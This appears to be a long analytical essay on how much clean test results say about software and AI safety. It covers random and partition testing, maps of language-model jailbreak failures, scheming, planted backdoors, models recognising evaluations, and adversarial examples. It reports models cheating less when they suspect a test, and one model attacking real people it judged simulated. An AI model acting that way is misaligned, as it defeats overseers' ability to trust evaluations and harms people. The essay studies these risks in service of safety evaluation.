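In one simulation, the defect filled 10 per cent of the input space, and the inputs followed a random walk in which each step covered at most 3 per cent of the range. With independent random inputs, the program would have averaged about nine cycles between failures. On the random walk, it averaged more than 100. After 100 cycles without a failure, it could be expected to run for more than 1,000 further cycles, because by then the inputs had usually moved away from the defect.

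A hundred independent clean tests would practically rule out a defect of this size, since the chance that all of them would miss it is about 1 in 38,000. A hundred clean steps of a random walk are much weaker evidence. A red-teamer who spends an afternoon on small variations of one prompt may have similarly weak evidence.

Bishop suggested that engineers could use this result to speed up testing. Larger steps between inputs reach a defect sooner, as long as they aren't so large that they jump over it.

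### Adaptive random testing

Chen and colleagues designed adaptive random testing to take advantage of clustering without requiring the tester to know where the regions are. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Test one input chosen at random.
2. If it passes, draw ten candidate inputs at random.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest input already tested.
4. Test the candidate for which this distance is greatest, and return to step 2.

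If $T$ is the set of tested inputs and $C$ the set of candidates, the next test is the candidate $c$ that maximises

$$\min_{t \in T} \lVert c - t \rVert.$$

The researchers tried this on 12 published numerical programs of 30 to 200 statements, after inserting three to nine errors into each. They ran each program 3,000 times and counted the tests needed to reach the first failure. Adaptive testing needed fewer tests than random testing on all 12 programs, but the reduction ranged from 1 to 52 per cent, and was at least 34 per cent for nine of them. One of those nine took 1,608 tests instead of 3,065. Five of the nine have only one numerical input, so a failure region has no second direction in which it could be thin.

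Mao simulated two-dimensional failure regions and searched for them with a related method to measure how much their shape matters. The method needed about 76.5 per cent as many tests as random testing to find blocks, 95 per cent for strips and 97 per cent for points. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) report that Chan and colleagues thought blocks and strips were more common than points. But spreading the tests brings little benefit if a large share of the connected regions are strips.

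The method also has difficulty when the input space has many dimensions. Chen, Kuo and Liu found that it places too many tests near the edges of the space, and that this bias grew as the number of dimensions rose from one to four. The amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the number of tests, though testers can reduce it by comparing candidates only with recent tests.

### How much knowing the shape can help

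Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, worked out how much any testing method could gain from knowing a failure region's shape, size and orientation but not its location. As Huang and colleagues summarise the result, even a method with that knowledge needs, on average, at least half as many tests as random testing to find the first failure.

A short argument shows why. Suppose that the region fills a fraction $\theta$ of the input space and is equally likely to be anywhere. Each test can hit at most a fraction $\theta$ of the possible locations, so the chance that test number $i$ is the first to find the failure is at most $\theta$. The best a tester can do is to avoid all overlap, so that each of the first $1/\theta$ tests has the full chance $\theta$. The average number of tests is then

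$$\sum_{i=1}^{1/\theta} i\,\theta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\theta}+1\right),$$

whereas random testing takes $1/\theta$ on average. For the block in the example above, these figures are 50.5 and 100. Chen and Merkel found that some existing methods already come close to the limit without making the assumptions behind it. The 52 per cent saving on one of the 12 programs slightly exceeds it, which is possible because the limit is an average over all locations and each program's failures are in a particular place.

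The limit applies to how fast a tester finds a failure, but a tester who has found none gains more from knowing the shape of the failure region. In the example, 100 clean grid tests rule out a 10-by-10 block completely, while random testing needs 459 clean tests for 99 per cent confidence and never reaches certainty. But the number of grid tests still grows in proportion to $1/\theta$. Ruling out a block that fills a billionth of the input space takes about a billion tests, even when the tester knows its exact shape. Clustering alone therefore does little to reduce the number of tests needed when failures are very rare.

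### Dividing inputs into classes

Testers can try to avoid these numbers by grouping inputs by what they have in common instead of by how close they are. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few inputs from each. Red-teamers do something similar when they test a model separately on fraud, malware and self-harm. If one test can represent a whole class, even one with a billion inputs, a hundred tests might cover everything.

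Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, objected that one test represents a class of inputs only if the class is homogeneous, meaning that the program succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. Partition testing goes wrong when a tested input passes and another input in the same class later fails. Testers can always say afterwards that a finer division would have separated the two inputs, but they needed that division before testing.

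Testers also cannot easily check that a class is homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor gave the example of a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. A tester might put all equilateral triangles in one class and find that the program gets one of them right. To know that it gets the others right, the tester would have to show that no equilateral triangle produces a different answer. Showing this for every class would prove the program correct, and testing would be unnecessary.

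Hamlet and Taylor also simulated how often partition testing finds a failure. When they drew up classes as Duran and Ntafos had in earlier work, random testing was always at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing, and in one case 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Running one test in each of 100 classes without a failure therefore gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes millions of random tests without a failure, and Hamlet and Taylor argued that no clever choice of classes makes up for a difference that large.

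But the simulations also weaken the objection about homogeneity. Letting the failure rate in the bad classes fall as low as 20 per cent, instead of keeping it above 90 per cent, made partition testing at most 22 per cent less effective. Partition testing benefited most from having classes in which failures were concentrated. Hamlet and Taylor recommended "suspicion testing", testing most heavily where trouble is likely, such as in code by the least experienced programmer or code with a history of failure.

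The case for regions can therefore rest on a weaker assumption than homogeneity, namely that any class containing failures fails at a rate of at least $r$. The chance that $k$ random tests from such a class all pass is then at most $(1-r)^k$. If $r$ is 40 per cent and each class gets ten tests, that chance is 0.6 per cent, so 1,000 tests would probably be enough to check 100 classes. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how often people use each class. If only one real request in a million belonged to the bad class, a tester sampling ordinary traffic would need about 7.5 million clean conversations to rule out the same problem with 95 per cent confidence.

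This is the strongest argument for testing by region, and language models do have some regions like this. Perez and colleagues trained a question-writing model that exploited one of them, and a tester who had tried ten of its questions would almost certainly have seen a failure.

The value of $r$ is hard to justify. If a class fails only 1 per cent of the time, all ten tests pass in 90 per cent of campaigns. Past failures aren't a reliable guide, because testers notice the classes that fail often. Hamlet and Taylor add that once programmers have fixed the faults a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. If a language model passes old attack prompts after retraining, the retraining may have removed the whole failure region or only the part that contained those prompts.

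### A map of failures in language models

Applying this to a language model requires a measure of how similar two prompts are. Software testers faced the same problem with programs that read text. Chen and colleagues described a measure that counts the categories of program function in which two inputs differ, and used it on ten Unix utilities. The functions of a sorting program are easy to list, but prompts differ in topic, language, tone, length and much else, and two prompts can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

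In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) scored prompts from 0 to 1 on two traits, how indirectly they make their request and how much authority they claim. They divided the resulting square into a 25 by 25 grid of 625 cells. An automated search then tried to fill every cell with the most harmful prompt it could find. It began with 100 prompts and repeatedly altered one of those it had stored. Two other language models judged each reply on ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's score. A new prompt replaced the one already in its cell if it scored higher.

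The search made 15,000 queries to each of three models: Meta's small Llama-3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini. A cell counted as failing if its stored prompt scored above 0.5.

| Target model | Cells reached | Failing cells | Failing share of cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form "attraction basins", extended regions where many different prompts lead to similar failures. They also ran shorter searches on five other models and found 28 cells that failed in all five. If each model's failing cells were scattered independently over the grid, the expected number of shared cells would be less than one. This suggests some common structure, although the searches used similar methods and may simply have concentrated on the same parts of the grid.

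The main map can't establish that the regions exist, because it keeps only the worst prompt in each cell. A failing cell shows that one prompt fails, but the others in it might all be safe. For Llama-3-8B, the search made an average of 38 queries for each cell it reached. If there were no regions and 7 per cent of prompts failed, scattered at random, about 94 per cent of cells with 38 random prompts each would still contain a failure. The failing cells would look connected because there would be so few others. For GPT-OSS-20B, a scattered failure rate of about 1.5 per cent would produce the observed share of failing cells. A map of this kind can therefore look much the same with or without regions. The 7 and 1.5 per cent figures aren't estimates of the real failure rates, since the search was neither random nor evenly spread.

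To tell the difference, researchers would have to draw fresh prompts from each cell, without selecting the worst, and measure what share of them make the system fail. If failures come in regions, a high share in one cell should predict high shares in neighboring cells.

Neighbouring cells may also be largely unrelated. Because the score is the highest of ten categories, one cell can fail on fraud and the next on violence. The choice of traits matters too, since the grid gives equal space to kinds of prompt, some of which may be far more common than others. When the researchers sampled prompts at random for Llama-3-8B, 15,000 queries reached only 33 of the 625 cells.

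The map also depends on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, a different automated search with the same budget reached 395 cells and found failures in 73 of them. A gradient-based search reached 217 cells and found no failures. A tester who used only that search would have reported no failures in a model with at least 146 failing cells.

Even taken at face value, the results are mixed. Munshi and colleagues describe the failures of GPT-OSS-20B as "rough, fragmented", and report that small changes in the two traits can switch the model between safe and harmful behaviour. If so, a test that finds no failure in one cell is weak evidence that this model is safe in neighbouring cells. They also assume that the space of behaviour is continuous and low-dimensional, so the smooth surfaces in their plots come partly from how they chose to represent the data.

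An experiment with defences gives better evidence that failures extend beyond single wordings. When the researchers placed an automatic paraphraser in front of Llama-3-8B, so that the model received a reworded version of each prompt, 70 per cent of the failing cells still failed. With another kind of rewriter, only 27 per cent did. At least some of this model's failures therefore don't depend on exact wording, though this measure too doesn't show how the model responds to the typical prompt in a cell.

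The clean result for GPT-5-Mini is the most impressive of the three, and three other search methods with the same budget also found no failures. Many of the model's scores were close to the threshold, with an average of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.50. This may be because the scoring formula gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their confidence, so a reply that both judges call safe might never score above 0.5.

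How much safety the result implies depends on whether each cell is homogeneous, meaning that either all of its prompts cause failures or none do. The search made about 33 queries for each cell it reached. If every cell were homogeneous, one query in each would have been enough to show that the model is safe throughout the 452 cells. Without that assumption, even 33 random prompts from a cell would only bound its failure rate at about 9 per cent. The search never reached the other 173 cells.

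## The view that clean tests cannot rule out hidden failures

Widely spread tests catch failures that cover large regions of inputs, but sceptics worry about failures that even these tests would miss. For any finite list of tests, one can imagine a system that behaves well on everything in the list and badly on everything else. The test results alone can't distinguish this system from a safe one.

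Clean tests cannot rule out hidden failures in any system, so this limit is not alarming by itself. Inspections alone cannot rule out that a bridge stands only while it is being inspected, but engineers know enough about steel to ignore that possibility. Nobody understands language models that well, and the newest ones often recognise when they are being tested.

### Twenty to one

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that clean tests can rule out scheming, in which a badly misaligned model intentionally tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. In Redwood's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, he asks how convincing a clean result would have to be before a developer could rely on it.

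Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is a schemer. It wants a test procedure that would block 95 per cent of schemers but only 10 per cent of innocent models. The chance of deploying a schemer would then be 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. An innocent model would pass 90 per cent of the time and a schemer 5 per cent, so an innocent model would be 18 times as likely to pass. Shlegeris rounds this to "about 20".

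The 1 per cent is the chance, before testing, that the model is a schemer and will pass. Once a model has passed, the chance that it is a schemer is slightly higher, at 1.4 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes a factor of about 25.

| How strongly a pass favours innocence | Chance that a model that passed is a schemer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no evidence) | 20% |
| 2 to 1 | 11% |
| 9 to 1 | 2.7% |
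| 18 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 25 to 1 | 1.0% |

Shlegeris thinks that unsuccessful red-teaming might reduce the odds that a model is a schemer by a factor of 2, but that a factor of 10 would be really hard to reach. Even a technique that correctly identifies schemers and innocent models 90 per cent of the time only gives a factor of 9. To reach 20, the developer must be about 95 per cent sure that its procedure would have exposed a schemer.

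Running more tests doesn't necessarily make the developer any surer. Suppose that half of all schemers are careless and misbehave in one test in a hundred, while the other half behave perfectly until deployment. If innocent models always pass, then

$$P(\text{clean}\mid\text{schemer}) = 0.5\times 0.99^n + 0.5.$$

After 500 tests, a careless schemer has less than a 1 per cent chance of having a clean record, and the result favours innocence by 1.99 to 1. Five million more tests could not raise this above 2 to 1. The remaining doubt is whether this kind of test can expose careful schemers at all.

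The 20 per cent and the factor of 2 are Shlegeris's own judgements, not experimental results, and he accepts that simple tests might catch the weakest schemers. He is pessimistic only about clean results, and thinks red-teaming could provide very strong evidence that a model *is* scheming, for example if the model seized an apparent chance to escape and lied about what it was doing.

### Why a harder search may not help

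If ordinary tests are too weak, testers can search harder, using automated methods that may draw on the model's internals. Shlegeris objects that language models are not very robust, so a strong enough search will probably find inputs that make even an innocent model misbehave. Finding such an input is therefore weak evidence that the model is a schemer.

A developer could still insist on a clean result. Suppose a search is strong enough to make 99.5 per cent of schemers and 90 per cent of innocent models misbehave. A clean result would be 20 times as likely from an innocent model as from a schemer, as required, but nine out of ten innocent models would fail. The developer would have to abandon most of its innocent models or find another way to interpret their failures.

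The kind of misbehaviour might help to distinguish a schemer from an innocent model, because a schemer's bad actions may be more coherent and goal-directed than an innocent model's mistakes. But a search for coherent misbehaviour may find it in innocent models, and a search of a schemer may turn up only incoherent failures because they are easier to find. Shlegeris also points out that nobody knows how often a given model would do suspicious things if it were innocent. Researchers could try the search on models they had deliberately trained to scheme, but they would have to be very confident that a real schemer would respond the same way.

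A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if the developer has trained the model on similar adversarial prompts, because the model may have learned to behave safely only on prompts like those.

Shlegeris sees an additional problem for outside auditors. Developers will want to see the results before deciding what counts as a pass, because the results are likely to be ambiguous, and he expects that decision to be subjective and easy to manipulate. He still recommends some red-teaming, but suggests that a reasonable developer in a hurry put three times as much effort into other control measures, which aim to prevent harm even if the model is a schemer, as into red-teaming.

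### Triggers that black-box tests cannot find

A proof from cryptography supports part of the sceptical view. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays someone else to train a model. The trainer might leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a trigger switches on. The paper proves that any model can contain triggers that no efficient black-box test will find. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and "efficient" roughly means that it doesn't need an astronomical amount of computation.

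The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that shows who sent a message, and it is secure if nobody else can feasibly forge it. Most secure communication on the internet relies on the same assumption, so anyone who rejects the proof on these grounds would also have to doubt that this communication is secure.

Under this assumption, even a tester who could query both the original model and the backdoored one would have almost no chance of finding an input on which they differ. A clean result is therefore almost exactly as likely with the backdoor as without it, even after a trillion tests. The smoothness assumption also fails, because whoever holds the secret can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. Every input that passes is therefore close to one that fails.

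Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the model's weights and training data. They described this as a proof of concept, and it covers specific algorithms much simpler than those used to train modern language models. The black-box result is more general, but it too shows only that hidden backdoors are possible, and it gives no reason to think that any particular model has one.

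Researchers have also planted triggers without cryptography. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including training on failures that red-teaming had found.

More recent work shows limits on what an attacker can hide in this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence training only through labels, which mark the examples that should get the bad response. If the attack works, the trained model reliably distinguishes triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good detector. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it through labels.

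Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same general form. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was hard.

This is not much help to a tester with a clean result, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers and a clean campaign has found none. Kaneko says that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. A trigger can be easy to learn but almost impossible to find by chance. If it is a phrase of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10^{40}$ phrases to try.

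### Models that recognise tests

Deployment may also differ from testing in some way that the model can detect. If the model's behaviour depends on that difference, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves in deployment.

The newest models often suspect that they are in a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

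In about 29 per cent of transcripts, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different measures, so they don't show how fast the tendency is growing. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

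A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it doesn't, inputs effectively fall into two classes, those the model takes for tests and those it takes for real use. Even a million clean tests from the first class leave the failure rate in the second unknown. Similarity between inputs doesn't help, because a small detail can make one of two nearly identical requests look artificial and so put them in different classes.

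In the worst case, the model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, and the 96 per cent of cases in which it was suspicious provide no evidence about real use. Only 40 of a thousand clean tests would then count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3 to about 7 per cent. Even this bound assumes that the 40 tests are representative of real use and that the testers noticed every case in which the model was suspicious.

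AISI's figure doesn't show how often suspicion changes behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this. For a related measurement in the card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored the findings. The scores indicated that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Anthropic models. These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse.

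A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

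Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate of about zero in almost every environment of a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, which at first looked like remarkable honesty. Then the model cheated on a task from a public programming benchmark, which had exploitable flaws but was not a deliberate trap. Sceptics would expect this pattern, although the work took only a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative.

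OpenAI researchers found a difference in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

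The two findings may be compatible, since the line that peralice added also contained information about what the benchmark measured. If so, a model's behavior in a test depends mainly on what it infers the testers are looking for. Tests can then make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the developer has to measure the difference for each model. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to do this.

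Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, even when the model thinks its targets are simulated. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them.

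### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's behaviour can't settle the question, testers can try to examine how the model works. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger proposed requiring developers to show that they understand their models, not just that the models behave well. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made a similar case for outside auditors in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that access to a model's weights and internal activity allows auditors to attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it. They also wanted auditors to see how the developer had trained the model.

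Internal evidence is valuable mainly because it might expose schemers that behave well in every test. If red-teaming results favour innocence by 2 to 1 and an inspection of the internals favours it by 10 to 1, the combined evidence favours it by 20 to 1, provided that the two methods don't tend to miss the same schemers.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an encouraging early result for models with planted triggers like those in *Sleeper Agents*. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. The classifier recognised the misbehaviour when the trigger was present, so a tool like this could raise an alarm during deployment, but it would have nothing to detect in tests that never included the trigger.

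Hubinger's proposal requires much more than an alarm, and the researchers best placed to meet that requirement have become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on more immediate problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where Lindsey (2026) writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

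These tools are increasingly needed because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Testers who rely on written reasoning to tell whether a model suspects a test will therefore miss more cases.

### How likely hidden failures were to begin with

A critic of the sceptical view can point out that researchers planted the best-documented triggers. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues also concerns a trainer who hides a trigger deliberately. Ordinary training may never produce anything similar. Kaneko's result makes an accidental cryptographic trigger seem especially unlikely, since even an attacker can't install one through labels alone. It is easier to imagine a model acquiring a simpler trigger by accident, and whether training would favour one depends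 partly on the model's architecture.

The demand for 20 to 1 evidence depends on assuming a 20 per cent chance of scheming. A developer who starts at 2 per cent needs a factor of only about 2 to get down to 1 per cent, which Shlegeris thinks red-teaming might provide, while one who starts at 50 per cent needs a factor of 99. Two people can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to deploy the model. Most of the confidence comes from the prior, as it does with Littlewood and Strigini's software.

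Models' ability to recognise tests is harder to dismiss as something researchers planted. According to cheema, it has increased as models have become more capable, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Ordinary training can therefore produce a model that notices the difference between testing and real use. A hidden failure of this kind would require that ability, among other things, though recognising a test isn't itself scheming.

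Another reply is that several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Five independent findings that each favour innocence by 2 to 1 together favour it by 32 to 1, more than Shlegeris asks for. Developers do combine evidence this way. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies this reasoning to severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and its review of how it trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

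The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence don't share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a schemer would pass all five of the checks above for a single reason, such as an ability to recognise tests. The combined evidence then favours innocence by about 8 to 1 instead of 32 to 1, and a developer who initially put the chance that the model is a schemer at 20 per cent would still put it at 3 per cent. Evidence about how a developer trained a model is useful because the model can't change it by behaving well in a test.

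Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It argues separately that severe misalignment appearing only in certain contexts, the kind a trigger would produce, has low expected harm and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore depends partly on what happens after deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this should be true of AI control in general. It wants developers to keep testing models before release, but to rely mainly on releasing them in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorisation regularly.

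## What adversarial examples show about where failures lie

Ordinary training produces adversarial examples, often very close to inputs that the network handles correctly, so they are good evidence of where a network's failures lie when no one has planted any. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, because the distance between two images is easy to define. Each image is a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, and the distance is the length of the straight line between the two points.

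### Rare but close to everything

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network give that label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Random changes did far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51 per cent still got the right label.

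It is puzzling that a network can do well on new images when almost every image has a failure right next to it. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the failures are extremely improbable but "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a fraction between any two numbers on a line, but a number picked at random has no chance of being one. If failures were arranged like this, random tests would never hit one, and passing a test on one image would be no evidence about even its closest neighbours.

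Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every fraction wrong. It would pass any random test, even though every number it gets right is arbitrarily close to numbers it gets wrong. They objected that nothing explains why a network would learn such a strange rule.

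The comparison with fractions can't be literally right, because a neural network computes a continuous function of the pixels. If it gives a wrong label the highest score by a clear margin on one image, it also scores that label highest on every image close enough to that one, so each such failure lies inside a region of failures, however small.

The experiments by Szegedy and colleagues also suggest that these regions extend some distance. When the researchers pushed images further in the direction that had fooled a network, to a standard deviation of 0.1, the network still misclassified all of them. If the failures had been isolated points, most of these longer steps would have gone past them. A second network, trained on a separate half of the data, misclassified 43 per cent of the same images, but only 2.7 per cent of images with random noise of that size. Two networks trained on different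 images are unlikely to share the same isolated points of failure by chance.

### Flat boundaries and tilted ones

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) offered an explanation that needs no specks. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Someone who knows the weights can shift each of the $n$ pixels by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the total rises by

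$$\epsilon m n.$$

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and move the total by only about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 pixels, the deliberate change moves the total about a hundred times as far. Deep networks aren't linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that small steps in a straight line can fool them too.

A linear classifier's failures form one huge region, everything on the wrong side of a flat boundary. An adversarial example is just a nearby point in that region.

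Tanay and Griffin doubted that linearity explains why the boundary is so near. Enlarging an image increases the effect of the deliberate change, but it also increases the total that the change has to overcome by the same proportion. When they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They also invented two classes of picture for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Moving a picture from the black class to the boundary turns its right half grey, which a person would also call halfway between the classes.

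Tanay and Griffin start their own explanation from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images hardly vary and still sort nearly all of them as before, but the tilt brings it closer to them. In one of their calculations, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of inputs, but shrinks the distance from a typical input to the boundary by a factor of about six. A tester with a few hundred random images could easily miss the difference between the two classifiers. Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, and found that enough regularisation, a penalty on overly complicated solutions, could prevent them in linear classifiers.

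To measure the regions directly, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) estimated how many independent directions lead from an input to a failure. They found that these directions span a whole subspace, as would also be expected if the regions are extended. The three accounts differ over why failures are so close to ordinary images, but none of them depends on failures being isolated points.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

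Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that even when failures form regions, random tests can take far longer to hit them than any tester could wait.

"Adversarial Spheres" used two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. A network had to identify which sphere a given point came from. In this task, unlike in any real application, the right answer is known for every input, and testers can draw as many inputs as they like from exactly the distribution that the claim is about.

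The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere. It made no errors. By the rule of three, its error rate was below about 1 in 7 million.

Then they ran a gradient-based search for errors from random starting points. After each step they put the point back on its sphere, so the right answer never changed. The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

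The failing points came from the same spheres as the random tests, which were just as likely to land on them as on any other points. Spreading the tests more evenly would not have helped, because placing a test within 0.18 of every point on the inner sphere would take more than $10^{370}$ tests.

In a random two-dimensional slice through the space, the network's boundary was close to a perfect circle between the two spheres. But in a slice along two directions that the search had found, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. The failures therefore included long connected stretches, even though 20 million random points had missed them all.

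The effect depended on the number of dimensions. With the same kind of network in 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though Gilmer and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove there were none.

They also trained a simpler network whose errors they could work out exactly. After a rotation of the input, this "quadratic network" computes

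$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the total is above 1. It is perfect if and only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned 500 correct coefficients, so no failing input existed. With only a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random tests, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper gives the number as 325 in one passage and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-11}$. Even at the higher rate, testers would need about 300 billion random points for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one error.

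On a random point, each coordinate contributes about 1/500 of the total, so the errors from coefficients that are too high cancel the errors from those that are too low. A search can shift a point's length onto the coordinates with bad coefficients, where the errors add up instead. A model of this kind with 2,000 dimensions could leave 62 per cent of its input unused and still have an estimated error rate of $10^{-14}$.

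In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all its coefficients correct, so that it made no errors, and continued to train it. Its average loss on test points, a measure of how wrong its answers were, kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. A developer who watched only the average loss would have missed these new errors.

### Why rare failures end up so close

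Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on the spheres, this closeness has little to do with the design of the network. Suppose a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, where $\mu$ is at most one half. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives 0.10.

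The proof relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in many high-dimensional spaces to gather close to any set that is not too small. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of the surface lies near the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. Errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. On the Earth, a cap around the North Pole with 1 per cent of the surface stops at 78.5 degrees north, far from most of the surface. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share comes down to about 6 degrees from the equator, close to most of the other points. A cap with a millionth of the surface still comes down to about 12 degrees.

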